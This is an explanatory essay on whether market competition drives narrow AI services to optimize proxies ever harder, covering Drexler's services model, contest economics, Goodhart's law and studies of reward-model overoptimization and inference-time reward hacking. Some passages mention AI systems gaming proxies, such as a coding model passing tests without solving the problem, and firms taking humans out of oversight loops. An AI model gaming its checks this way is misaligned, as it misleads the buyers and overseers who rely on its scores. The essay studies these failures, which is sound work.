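# Commercial incentives to maximize optimization strength within narrow AI services

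## What is the argument, and which assumption does it question?

An AI service is an AI system offered to perform a stated task with limited time and resources, such as translating a document, reading a medical scan or planning a delivery route. Some writers on AI safety hope that advanced AI will keep this form as it grows more capable, because a system that only translates has no reason to seek money, influence or its own survival. They imagine a future in which people use many such services, each confined to its task, and nobody needs a single machine that plans and acts across the whole world.

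The commercial objection to this hope concerns how hard providers will push for results within narrow tasks. Providers compete, and a customer who wants better code, more profitable trades or more sales from an advertisement has a reason to pick whichever system gets the best results. The market may then reward systems that pursue a narrow goal very forcefully, even if no buyer wants a broader system.

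### Breadth and strength

Task breadth is the range of activities and effects that a system's task covers. Optimization strength is how hard selection, training and search push a system toward high scores on its task. The two can vary separately, as an invented example from a school shows.

| | Mild optimization | Strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow task:** draw up the weekly timetable | The service tries arrangements until one has no clashes, then stops. | The service compares billions of arrangements and returns the one with the fewest idle hours for teachers. |
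| **Broad task:** run the school | The system handles staffing, purchases and timetables much as last year's managers did. | The system changes anything within its reach, admissions included, to get the highest exam average. |

Most writing about dangerous AI concerns the bottom right-hand cell, while the commercial argument concerns the one above it. In that cell, the count of idle hours is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the buyer or the public values. The true value is what the proxy is meant to track, in this case a week that teachers and pupils can live with. The difference between the two matters little when a program stops at the first workable timetable. A program that compares billions of timetables will find some that score very well but suit nobody, such as one with a day of seven lessons without a break.

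### Drexler's model

The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) states the hope most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He was responding to an older picture, familiar from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI improves itself until it becomes a single superhuman agent with its own goals. In Drexler's alternative, comprehensive AI services, general capability comes from many task-focused services.

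The claim that the services are "comprehensive" rests on the observation that developing a new service is itself a task that services can perform. Suppose a client wants aircraft designs and no service provides them. Other services interpret the request, suggest ways to meet it, build and train a system, test it, and monitor it once it is in use. Together they can extend the collection to any task that people want done. No single service has to be able to do everything, and none has to rewrite itself, because a separate development process produces the improved versions.

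Safety in this model depends heavily on services being bounded. Drexler writes that they typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His main example is translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the translated text. A translator could draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still gain nothing from acquiring more computers or preventing its own shutdown, since neither would help it translate the page. Drexler borrows Bostrom's own thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which means that a highly intelligent system can have a goal that ends within a minute.

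Drexler expected distinct systems for distinct tasks. Instead, a single large language model now translates, summarizes, answers medical questions and writes code, and developers adapt it to each job with further training or written instructions. Drexler's definition of a service still applies, because it specifies the task offered and not the kind of system that performs it, but a service with a narrow task may now run on a general system.

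Drexler's model includes no claim that services will pursue their tasks gently. He calls the development of strong optimization power "a given", and even counts it as a safeguard because he thinks it can confine a system to its job. The inference from "narrow" to "mild" is easier to see in a summary of the model in *Comments on CAIS* by the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), one of Drexler's critics. Ngo had discussed the model with Drexler several times and revised his outline of it after Drexler's comments. In Ngo's summary, no entity will optimize extremely hard toward its goals in the way that safety researchers have feared, firstly because each service will be fairly specialized and will attend only to the current episode. Read carefully, this excludes only the hard pursuit of open-ended, long-range goals, but a hasty reader will conclude that a specialized service is a mild one. The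 assumption in question is that limiting a service's task also limits how hard it optimizes.

### Where optimization enters

Optimization can enter at three points, and Drexler's bounds directly limit only one of them, the search a service performs while it runs. A timetabling program tries arrangements and a chess program tries moves, and either can examine only so many candidates if the answer is due within a second. Limits on time and computing power therefore restrain this search, at least until customers offer to pay for more of both.

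Training happens earlier, when developers choose a metric and adjust the system until its score goes up. The finished product may then run as fixed software that learns nothing further. Drexler notes that developers can devote far more information, computation and time to training than a typical job requires, so a translation that takes one second may rely on months of optimization. Much then depends on the choice of metric. Drexler mentions the chatbot XiaoIce, whose training objectives include supportive emotional relationships with its users and the longest possible conversations. The chatbot can pursue the second objective without doing anything except chat.

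The third point is that the market selects among finished products, and this selection can be strong even if no developer optimizes hard. Suppose a hundred firms release timetabling services whose scores are normally distributed, with differences due as much to luck as to effort. On average, the best of the hundred scores about two and a half standard deviations above the mean. If all schools choose that one, their timetables come from a strongly selected system, even though each firm did only ordinary work.

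Drexler answers part of this by arguing that optimizing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, which requires no open-ended activity in the world. That seems right for any single round of development, but in a competitive market the rounds don't end, because a firm that finishes one version starts on the next as its rivals do the same. Drexler also grants that goals such as acquiring resources, which would only interfere with a service's work, come naturally to the human organizations that use it. The drive for ever higher scores can therefore come entirely from the firm, without the service having any such goal.

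### The argument in steps

The commercial argument then runs as follows.

1. Buyers compare the providers of an AI service by results on its task.
2. Stronger optimization improves those results.
3. Customers move to the provider with the better results.
4. Rival providers must follow or lose the business.
5. Optimization strength therefore rises across the market while the task stays the same.

The first premise assumes that performance determines which system buyers choose. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes performance, meaning how well a system does the relevant tasks compared with its rivals, from cost and from date, meaning how early the system is available. He uses the distinction to discuss how unsafe systems might outcompete safe ones, but it applies equally to ordinary purchases. A hospital may choose a cheaper or more consistent system over the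 one that performs best. Premise 1 therefore depends on whether buyers prefer reliability, low cost and predictability to small gains in performance.

Premise 2 is close to a truism if "results" means the proxy, since optimization raises the score by definition. If "results" means the true value, the premise may fail, which raises the question of what goes wrong when a provider pursues a fixed task harder. Premises 3 and 4 are economic claims that depend on when the stronger optimizer wins customers. A school with a workable timetable has little reason to switch suppliers for a slightly better one, and if customers don't switch, their supplier has little reason to try to catch up with its rivals.

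The fifth step follows if the other four hold, but one can also check it against the record of advertising, trading and coding services. Another test is whether buyers' desire for other qualities, such as reliability, weakens optimization or gives providers another score to maximize.

All five steps could be true of a market in which everyone gains, as is probably the case for some services. To show that rising optimization strength causes harm, the argument needs two more assumptions, that the score leaves out something important and that the provider does not bear the consequences. Drexler's claim about confinement is relevant to the first, because if stronger optimization keeps a service on its task, the score may leave out less that matters. The second depends on whether competition or law can make providers bear those consequences.

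### The pull toward agency

Readers may confuse this argument with a more familiar one, that competition will turn tools into agents. Gwern Branwen made that case in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". He argues that agents outperform tools because they can improve things that tools must leave alone, including their own thinking, so people who want performance will end up building agents. Scott Alexander (2019) leans toward the same view in *Book Review*, his discussion of Drexler's report. He imagines a tool that studies past attempts to make paperclips and gives its plans to a human, who then makes paperclips ten per cent more effectively. He reasons that if an agent would do better, there will eventually be pressure to build it. Drexler disagrees because he thinks a collection of services can supply whatever an agent could.

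Other versions of the claim rely on the market to different degrees. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, laboratories try to make their systems more agent-like because it makes business sense and users want it. The argument in the forum post *Tools want to become agents* doesn't depend on customers. Its author imagines a tool AI that must find the best plan within its controller's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which is unusually good at what it does, so the best plan may well be to use the AI as an agent.

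These are all predictions about the kind of system people will build. The argument about narrow services would hold even if they were all false and the world settled into the pattern Drexler describes. The argument is not entirely separate from these predictions, though, because *Aren't AIs just tools?* also claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. If that is correct, a market that paid only for strength would also get some breadth.

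Ngo's worry about human oversight also involves commercial incentives, which makes it easier to confuse with the present argument. He expects firms to take people out of the loop for efficiency. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. In Ngo's account, the narrow systems then merge into one that decides and acts, perhaps under an unbounded instruction such as maximizing shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees about the danger and thinks it more relevant than other threats. In his own report, Drexler is less concerned about the likelihood. He argues that the incentive to hand over strategic decisions is weak because the stakes are high, speed matters less, and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. Whoever is right, Ngo's scenario involves AI systems becoming broader.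 The present argument doesn't require that, because a translation or timetabling service can come under severe pressure for results while all its human managers keep their jobs.

Ngo sums up his objections to the whole model as a dilemma. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure that it is safe on its own, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He defends the second half by arguing that many complex tasks do not split into separable parts and that systems trained as a whole already beat systems assembled from parts that humans designed. He gives less support for the first half, and his examples concern breadth. They are agents trained freely in simulated worlds and an overseer service that makes long plans and commands all the others. "Powerful" covers both dimensions in the school example, and Ngo does not distinguish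 between them. Providers could face the first half of his dilemma even with services that never grow broader, if customers keep paying for stronger ones.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, comes closest to stating the narrower argument directly, in a worry that Alexander reports in his review. Christiano expects AI services to be better at meeting objective criteria than at improving the world in some vaguer sense. "Maximize clicks to this site" is an objective criterion, whereas giving the site's visitors something of real value is hard to specify. AI may therefore be more useful to people who want the clicks than to people who want the value. This worry is about proxies and narrow tasks, and it applies even if the AI is not an agent. Alexander remarks that Drexler does not specifically discuss it, although Drexler comes close when he warns that competition may favor systems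 whose advice is appealing but harmful.

Christiano's worry, as Alexander describes it, explains which targets AI will serve best, but not why each provider would have to optimize harder than the last. A seller without rivals might be content with a service that was good enough, so the argument also needs competition. Ngo invokes competition for a different purpose, and Kokotajlo supplies some vocabulary for it. The five steps combine ideas from all these writers and are not any one author's position. The writers give the least support to the middle steps, in which customers move to the better performer and rivals have to follow.

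## When does the stronger optimizer win the customers?

Whether customers move to the better performer, and whether rivals then have to follow, depends on how the reward for performance grows, which varies by service.

### Three kinds of reward

A trade-execution service buys and sells securities for an investment firm. If one exchange briefly offers a share for less than another will pay, the service whose order arrives first takes the whole profit, and the runner-up gets nothing, even if it was only a millionth of a second late. This is a rank payoff, a reward that depends on being better than rivals, so a service that doubles its speed gains nothing if a rival is still faster.

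An ad-conversion service chooses which advertisement to show each visitor to a website, so that more of them buy. If a shop earns $30 on each sale, raising sales from 20 to 21 per thousand visitors brings it another $30, and so does raising them from 21 to 22. The shop's earnings rise steadily with the service's quality, and further improvement is always worth something to the shop, whether or not a competitor's service improves too.

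An invoice-reading service copies the supplier, the amount and the due date from scanned invoices into a firm's accounts. Suppose the firm receives 10,000 invoices a month and each one the service misreads takes $4 of a clerk's time to correct. At 98 per cent accuracy the errors cost $800 a month, and at 99.9 per cent they cost $40. The firm would then pay at most another $40 a month for perfect accuracy rather than have the clerk correct the remaining errors. This is in practice a threshold payoff, a reward that stops growing once performance is good enough, because each avoided error still saves $4 but few errors remain.

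A provider's reward can have a different shape from the buyers' rewards above. A provider with 5,000 customers like this one could in principle charge them a total of $200,000 a month for removing the last errors, so it may keep improving the service long after any single customer has stopped caring. An ad-conversion provider may face something close to a rank payoff even though its customers' gains rise steadily, because they may all buy from whichever service converts best.

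Buyers who compete with each other can also create rank payoffs. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that the value of an AI agent to one buyer depends on which agents other buyers have. Bargaining is their clearest case. A negotiator who is less desperate for a deal gets better terms, and an owner can in theory give an AI negotiator whatever preferences serve that purpose. If everyone does so, they warn, the result may be a "race to the bottom" in which the parties destroy gains they could have shared. The task is still narrow, but each buyer wants a tougher service because the other buyers have tough ones. Hadfield and Koh also note that some agents may collaborate best with others of the same type, which would give buyers a reason to choose the common service over the strongest one.

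### Small leads in large markets

"The Economics of Superstars", a 1981 article by Sherwin Rosen, explains how a small lead can win most of a market. This happens mainly because buyers do not regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and because a performer can reach a much larger audience at little extra cost. A slightly better singer can therefore sell records to nearly everyone while the next best sells few, so incomes differ far more than talent does.

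AI services fit the second part fairly well, since a provider can run the same model for a thousand customers or a million. But each use takes computing power, and a provider that runs short must turn customers away to its rivals. Hadfield and Koh expect concentration if a firm's marginal cost, the cost of each further unit, falls as it deploys more AI agents. One route they describe is a feedback loop in which agents generate training data as they work, and the data improves the agents. A small lead could then grow, and winning customers early would be worth more than the first year's sales.

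*Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005), a survey of the subject, reports that economists do not agree on how talent and success are related. Its author, Moshe Adler, had proposed a rival to Rosen's theory in 1985. He argued that people enjoy an artist more when they can discuss the work with others who know it, so a star can emerge from a group of equally talented performers. An AI service could acquire customers in a similar way, because colleagues already know how to use it or other software already connects to it. To the extent that this happens, providers have more reason to be early and well known than to optimize harder. Adler's theory therefore weakens the commercial argument that Rosen's supports, though both may well apply in the same market.

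### How much rivals spend

Neither theory gives a figure for how hard providers will push. Economists often calculate one with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980 to study spending to win political favors. When the model is applied to AI services, each provider's chance of winning a prize worth V equals its share of total spending. Losers do not get their money back. Corchón notes in the survey *The theory of contests* that the chance can also stand for a share of the prize, which suits a market where several providers have customers.

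Suppose a provider spends x and its rivals together spend S. Its expected profit is Vx/(x + S) − x. One more dollar of spending raises its expected winnings by VS/(x + S)², so it keeps adding dollars until this expression falls to 1. If all n providers are equal, S is (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Putting these into the expression and solving for x gives

x = (n − 1)V/n².

With a prize of 100, the results are as follows.

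| Equal rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

In this model, a provider with no rival has no reason to spend anything, so the arrival of a first competitor makes each service optimize harder. Each further rival raises total spending but lowers what each provider spends, because another dollar buys a smaller share of the prize when others have already spent a great deal. The model therefore does not support the common assumption that a crowded market drives every provider to greater effort. The winning product may still be more extreme, because the market has more products to select from, as in the earlier example of a hundred timetabling firms.

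Two other changes do increase each provider's effort. Spending is proportional to the prize, so if the market for a service doubles, each provider's spending doubles too. In Corchón's version, which also includes the price of effort, if the price of computing power halves, each provider spends the same amount and buys twice as much computing. Optimization strength could therefore rise year after year as the market grows and computing gets cheaper, even if competition became no fiercer.

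The model does not specify what the money is spent on. Corchón's examples include lawyers' fees, lobbying and election advertising, and a provider of AI services can likewise hire a larger sales team. Providers spend the money on stronger optimization only when buyers decide by the score and there is no cheaper way to impress them.

### How sharply small leads decide

In the basic model, a provider that spends 10 per cent more than its only rival wins 52 per cent of the time. To allow for contests that are more or less decisive, Tullock raised each contestant's spending to a power, here called r, before calculating the chances of winning. With r at 0, spending makes no difference. A provider with the same 10 per cent lead wins 55 per cent of the time with r at 2, and 72 per cent with r at 10.

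Equal rivals now spend r(n − 1)V/n² each, so doubling r from 1 to 2 doubles what each of two rivals spends, from 25 to 50. Together they spend 100, the whole value of the prize, so neither expects a profit. Lowering r from 1 to 0.5 cuts each rival's spending from 25 to 12.5. The claim that competition makes each service optimize harder therefore depends much more on r than on the number of competitors.

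The formula fails for two rivals once r exceeds 2, because each would have to spend more than 50 for an even chance of winning 100, and a provider could avoid that loss by spending nothing. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, found that rivals instead vary their spending unpredictably, and that their total never exceeds the prize on average. Raising r beyond 2 therefore does not raise average spending, although it can still produce expensive episodes. In the extreme case the top spender always wins, which is close to the race to make a trade. According to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*, half of the time two such rivals together spend more than the prize is worth, and with very many rivals this still happens 44 per cent of the time.

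Baye and colleagues compare their theory with an experiment by Millner and Pratt, in which pairs of people competed for a prize of $8. With r at 1, the theory predicts that each person will spend $2, and participants spent $2.24 on average. Raising r to 3 sharpened the contest and increased average spending by about half, to $3.34. The corrected theory predicts at most $4 in that case, while the faulty formula predicts $6. Small overspending like that at r = 1 is common in such experiments, and *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* lists several other examples of overspending. Firms may behave differently from people playing for a few dollars, but these results give no sign that real contestants spend less than the theory predicts.

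### What makes a lead decisive

Luck is one of the main influences on r, and tournament theory shows how it works. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1979) studies firms that pay employees by rank, for example by promoting one of two vice-presidents to president. Each worker's output is the sum of skill, which the worker can improve at a cost, and luck. The worker with the higher output gets the larger wage, however narrow the margin. Workers therefore invest in skill until the cost of a little more equals the wage gap multiplied by how much that extra skill raises their chance of winning. When luck varies more, the same improvement raises that chance by less. If luck follows a normal distribution, doubling its standard deviation halves the incentive to improve.

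For AI services, luck includes whatever prevents a buyer from seeing which service is better. Suppose one ad-conversion service produces 20 sales per thousand visitors and another produces 21. To detect the difference reliably, a shop would have to try each service on roughly 300,000 visitors. A large retailer can do that in a day, but a small one may never manage it and will choose on other grounds. So r may be high among a provider's large customers and low among its small ones. In trade execution, r is very high because there is little doubt about which order arrived first, though random delays can still decide a close race.

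Once every invoice-reading service is accurate enough, accuracy no longer determines which one customers choose. Providers may still compete on price, but r for accuracy is close to zero, and so is the return on making the service more accurate. Customers do have a strong reason to leave a provider that falls below the standard, so the pressure to improve accuracy is strong until a service meets it and weak after that.

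Lazear and Rosen also show that a reward for rank need not cause excessive effort. In their basic model, the employer chooses the gap between the winner's and loser's wages. If the gap is too large, workers invest more than their extra output is worth, and another employer can attract them by offering a smaller gap. Competition for workers therefore leads to the same investment as a piece rate, a wage that rises steadily with output.

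Nobody has that role in a market for AI services. The gap between winning and losing depends on how many customers move, and a customer who moves to a slightly better service does not consider what the resulting race costs the providers. There is also no rival organizer who could attract providers with a gentler contest. Lazear and Rosen's result also covers only value that the firm can sell, so it leaves out externalities, which are costs that fall on people who are neither seller nor buyer.

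### Why a reluctant provider keeps racing

Equal rivals in a contest have a coordination problem. Corchón points out that they would all be better off if the contest were abolished, because each spends money just to keep the same chance of winning. Suppose two providers compete for a prize of 100, with r at 1. If each spends 25, each expects a profit of 25. If they agreed to spend only 5 each, they would still have equal chances of winning, and each would expect a profit of 45. But a provider that broke the agreement and spent 17 would expect about 60, leaving the other with about 18. So each is tempted to break the agreement and has reason to fear that the other will.

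A provider can be in this position even if it thinks harder optimization is bad for its customers. Suppose one of the two dislikes the race so much that each dollar spent on it feels like two. Under Corchón's formula for unequal rivals, the reluctant provider then spends 11 and the other spends 22. The reluctant provider still spends because, even counting its dislike, it gains more than it loses from some spending.

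In this example, however, restraint does reduce spending. The total drops from 50 to 33, and the keener provider spends slightly less than before because it faces a weaker challenge. The reluctant provider's share falls from a half to a third, but its profit in money falls only from 25 to 22. So the fourth step of the commercial argument, that rivals must follow or lose the business, is too strong when r is 1, because a provider can spend less than its rival and lose only part of the business. It loses much more when r is higher. A provider that spends half as much as its rival wins a third of the time when r is 1, a fifth when r is 2, and one time in 33 when r is 5.

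An agreement to slow down may also fail because one provider benefits from the race. Corchón shows that a contestant who values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as its rival does better by competing than by taking an even chance and spending nothing. The same ratio applies to costs. If the prize is worth 100 and one provider can optimize at a quarter of its rival's cost, it spends 16, wins four times in five and expects a profit of 64. A truce with equal shares would give it only 50.

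Customers may not want providers to agree to reduce their effort. Corchón distinguishes contests that produce nothing of value, which a planner concerned with public welfare would stop, from contests such as research and development, which the planner might subsidize. If the providers' extra effort gives buyers better invoices and fewer bad trades, such an agreement looks much like a cartel. The case for restraint is stronger when the effort raises a proxy without raising the true value it stands for, or when it harms other people.

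### What releases providers from the race

When services are differentiated, a small gain in general performance persuades few customers to switch. If one coding service suits banks and another suits game studios, each provider can stop short of the highest attainable score without losing its main customers. This lasts only as long as buyers care about the difference between the services, and a large enough lead in performance may still win them over.

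Switching costs, such as the expense of retraining staff and rewriting software connections, reduce the part of the market that is open to competition. If 60 of every 100 customers will never switch, two equal providers compete for a prize of 40 instead of 100, and each spends 10 instead of 25. But a customer who is hard to lose is also more valuable to win. Providers may therefore compete very hard while buyers are choosing a provider for the first time, and relax only after most buyers have settled on one. Switching costs could therefore make the early race worse for a new kind of AI service.

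Market power relieves the strongest provider of competitive pressure first. In the example above, the provider that could optimize at a quarter of its rival's cost spent 16, but would have spent 25 against an equal competitor. The rival also spent 16, but its higher costs meant that this bought only a quarter as much effort. Some weak competitors drop out. In a contest with two equal leaders, Corchón's condition implies that a third provider spends nothing if its costs are at least twice theirs.

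A leader with no serious challenger can choose moderate optimization, deliberately stopping short of the highest attainable score, because it faces no pressure to keep up with other providers. But if its income rises steadily with the score, as when an advertising platform earns more from every additional sale, it still has a reason to optimize harder.

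## What goes wrong when a fixed task is pursued harder?

As the school example showed, a product's true value need not rise with its score, though buyers who pay for a higher score expect a better product. The true value may even fall if the service over-optimizes, which means pushing a proxy such as the score past the point where further gains lower the true value. A timetabling service can do this while only drawing up timetables.

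### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

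The mildest failure is called regressional. A score that tracks quality imperfectly is partly noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which is related to skill but far from the same thing. In the earlier example of a hundred timetabling firms, luck and effort contributed equally to the differences in score, so on average half of the winner's lead is luck. Schools that buy from the winner will be disappointed, but they will still do better on average than if they had picked a lower-scoring firm.

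Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. Selection pushes the score into a range where it no longer tracks the goal as it did before, as with the timetable that has no idle hours because one day has seven lessons without a break. Sometimes the designers fitted the measure to too few ordinary cases, and sometimes the measure itself stops working, like a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* warns that this failure is hard to anticipate, because a system that behaves well under mild optimization may change sharply with little warning.

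In the causal variant, someone acts on the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which raises the average without teaching them anything. A school could likewise relabel its idle hours as preparation time.

In the adversarial variant, a second party has its own goals. British authorities in colonial India are said to have paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them for the reward. A market for AI services has the same structure, since the buyer pays for the score and the seller wants the payment. The cheapest way to raise the score may be one the buyer would reject, as when a coding model passes its tests without solving the problem. The seller then has a reason to use that method, or at least not to check for it.

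Several of these effects often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant add that how much they matter depends on how strongly the proxy is optimized. A flawed score may therefore serve a market well for years and begin to fail only when providers optimize harder for it.

### When the score leaves something out

A score can correctly measure everything it covers and still omit things people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give conditions under which optimizing such a score eventually makes people worse off, whatever method the optimizer uses.

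In their model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. A designer gives an AI system a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. The system then gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

Any final state the system settles on must have every omitted attribute at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts, and raise the proxy further. The omitted attributes fall to their minimum even if the proxy does not penalize them.

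People may tolerate having some attributes at their minimum, either because they care little about them or because the minimum is acceptable. A second theorem gives two conditions for serious loss. The first is that any change to the world, if it goes far enough, leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This is usually true if each further unit of an attribute adds less value, or requires giving up more of the others, than the unit before. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall very low. For any level of welfare, optimization will then push people below it if that attribute's minimum is low enough.

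Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that ranks content on a website. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because measuring diversity is costly and measuring well-being is extremely hard.

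Suppose, for illustration, that the site begins with 1 point each of revenue and engagement and 7 points each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The service gradually shifts attention toward revenue and engagement. When all four attributes stand at 5, the proxy has risen from 2 to 10 and the total value has reached 20, the highest possible. If no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy can keep rising to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero. The total value is then also about 14.1, less than at the start. If the owner had run a trial during the first part of this process, they would have seen the service improve everything it was supposed to improve.

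The theorem applies to a narrow task such as ranking, but only if the service can affect what the proxy omits. A translation service that returns a page of text can't do much to a community's well-being, but it can still sacrifice unmeasured qualities of the text, such as tone, to raise its measured accuracy.

The result also depends on the proxy staying fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system holds the omitted attributes constant, optimizing a suitable proxy produces only real gains. People can also keep revising the proxy so that it always includes what they currently care about most. Each short stretch of optimization then helps, provided the system wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than people can react. A provider in a close race may struggle to meet that last condition, because it has more reason to release the next version than to reconsider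 the metric.

Proxies can also fail by rewarding something extra, and even a small extra reward can cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an AI system that earns a large reward for reaching a goal, which it can reach only through an intermediate state. After each success, the system must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy also gives even a twentieth of that reward for being in the intermediate state, the highest-scoring policy is to stay there forever and never reach the goal. A sales service that gets a little credit for every minute of conversation could fail in the same way, by keeping customers talking and selling them nothing.

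### Choosing the best of many answers

These models show that over-optimization can happen, but seeing how soon it happens requires a measure of how hard a service is optimizing. Best-of-n selection provides one. The service generates n answers to a request, a second model scores them, and the customer receives the highest-scoring one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes this as perhaps the most widely used way of steering a language model's output toward what people want while it runs. The scorer is usually a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. A provider can optimize harder just by paying for a larger n.

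Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what this does to the true value. Because human judgments were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, they let a large reward model stand in for people and called its scores the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then selected answers by a proxy's score and checked the gold score of the winners. The gold score first rose with n and later fell, and the following formula fitted it well:

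true value = d(a − bd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and d measures how far selection has moved the service's answers from its usual ones. It is 0 when n is 1 and grows slowly after that. The constant a reflects how much the first steps of selection help, and b reflects how quickly the proxy diverges from the true value. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000.

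If the proxy were the gold score plus ordinary random noise, the gold score would lag behind the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were always better in a reward model's training examples, the model will keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps.

With invented constants of a = 1 and b = 0.3, the formula gives the true values below. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, but it grew roughly in line with d, so the table sets the two equal.

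| Answers compared (n) | Proxy score (d) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 1,024 | 2.44 | 0.66 |

The true value peaks where d equals a/2b, at about 43 answers. A buyer who sees only the proxy will reward a provider for going on to 1,024, which brings little more true value than four answers and uses 256 times as much computing. If buyers could see the true value, they would reward a provider for stopping at about 43. The provider might well stop even earlier, because 16 answers already bring more than 96 per cent of the greatest possible benefit.

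Restraint by each provider may not be enough, because buyers can also select among answers. Suppose ten similar providers each stop at 43 candidate answers, and a customer sends each request to all ten and keeps the answer with the highest proxy score. The customer has in effect chosen the best of 430 candidates, and the true value falls from 0.83 to 0.73.

The peak is very sensitive to the quality of the proxy. Halving b to 0.15 moves it from 43 answers to about 180,000, far more than most customers would pay for. Doubling b to 0.6 lowers it to about 4. Two services can therefore perform the same task by the same method, yet one improves at every price a customer would consider while the other gets worse almost at once.

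Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more training data also reduced over-optimization. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved them less, but over-optimization was no worse than with a smaller model, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They also trained models against the proxy by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to get higher scores. The gold score followed a different formula but again rose and then fell, so the problem occurs in training as well as in search at run time.

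All these models were from the GPT-3 generation, and the constants are now of historical interest. Gao and colleagues warned that their formula may not hold for systems capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy, which theirs were not. They also noted that a gold reward model leaves out any difference between the labels and what people really want.

### Later findings on selection at run time

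More recent work uses problems with known answers, so it needs no stand-in. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a language model produce up to 512 answers to each question, let a reward model choose one, and counted how many of the chosen answers were correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at 512 answers. It fell from 11.5 to 8.5 per cent on the harder MATH-500, and from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Marking down unusual answers prevented much, but not all, of this loss. The language model had only 3 billion parameters and the reward models were modest too, so the size of the drop may not carry over to leading commercial systems.

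Selection can go wrong even without a separate reward model. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports experiments in which a language model's own average confidence served as the score. For one model on coding problems, selecting by this score worked well at first but became much worse as n, the number of answers, increased toward 128. With the same model and problems, a rule that favored answers in which confidence rose between the beginning and the end kept improving up to 128, so the harm came from the choice of proxy, not the number of answers.

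Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain why the curve so often has a single hump. They compare best-of-n with an auction, in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They prove that for best-of-n and some related methods, the true value changes direction at most once as optimization increases. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Because it may rise throughout, their theorem, called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", does not show that every proxy eventually fails.

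One of their experiments shows how small a harmful flaw in a proxy can be. The proxy agreed perfectly with the true reward except among the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers, where a higher score meant a lower reward. With about 50 or more candidates, a method that did not always pick the top-scoring answer got about 10 per cent more true reward than plain best-of-n. This is because 50 random answers have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one from the faulty top 5 per cent, and best-of-n will then always choose one of those. A provider that checked the proxy on randomly chosen answers would have found it right 19 times out of 20.

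Providers can delay the turning point by collecting more data, but the returns diminish quickly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) enlarged the 2022 experiment, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and comparing up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward that each could reach. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, the full 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the precise form is uncertain, but under either form each further gain takes far more data than the last.

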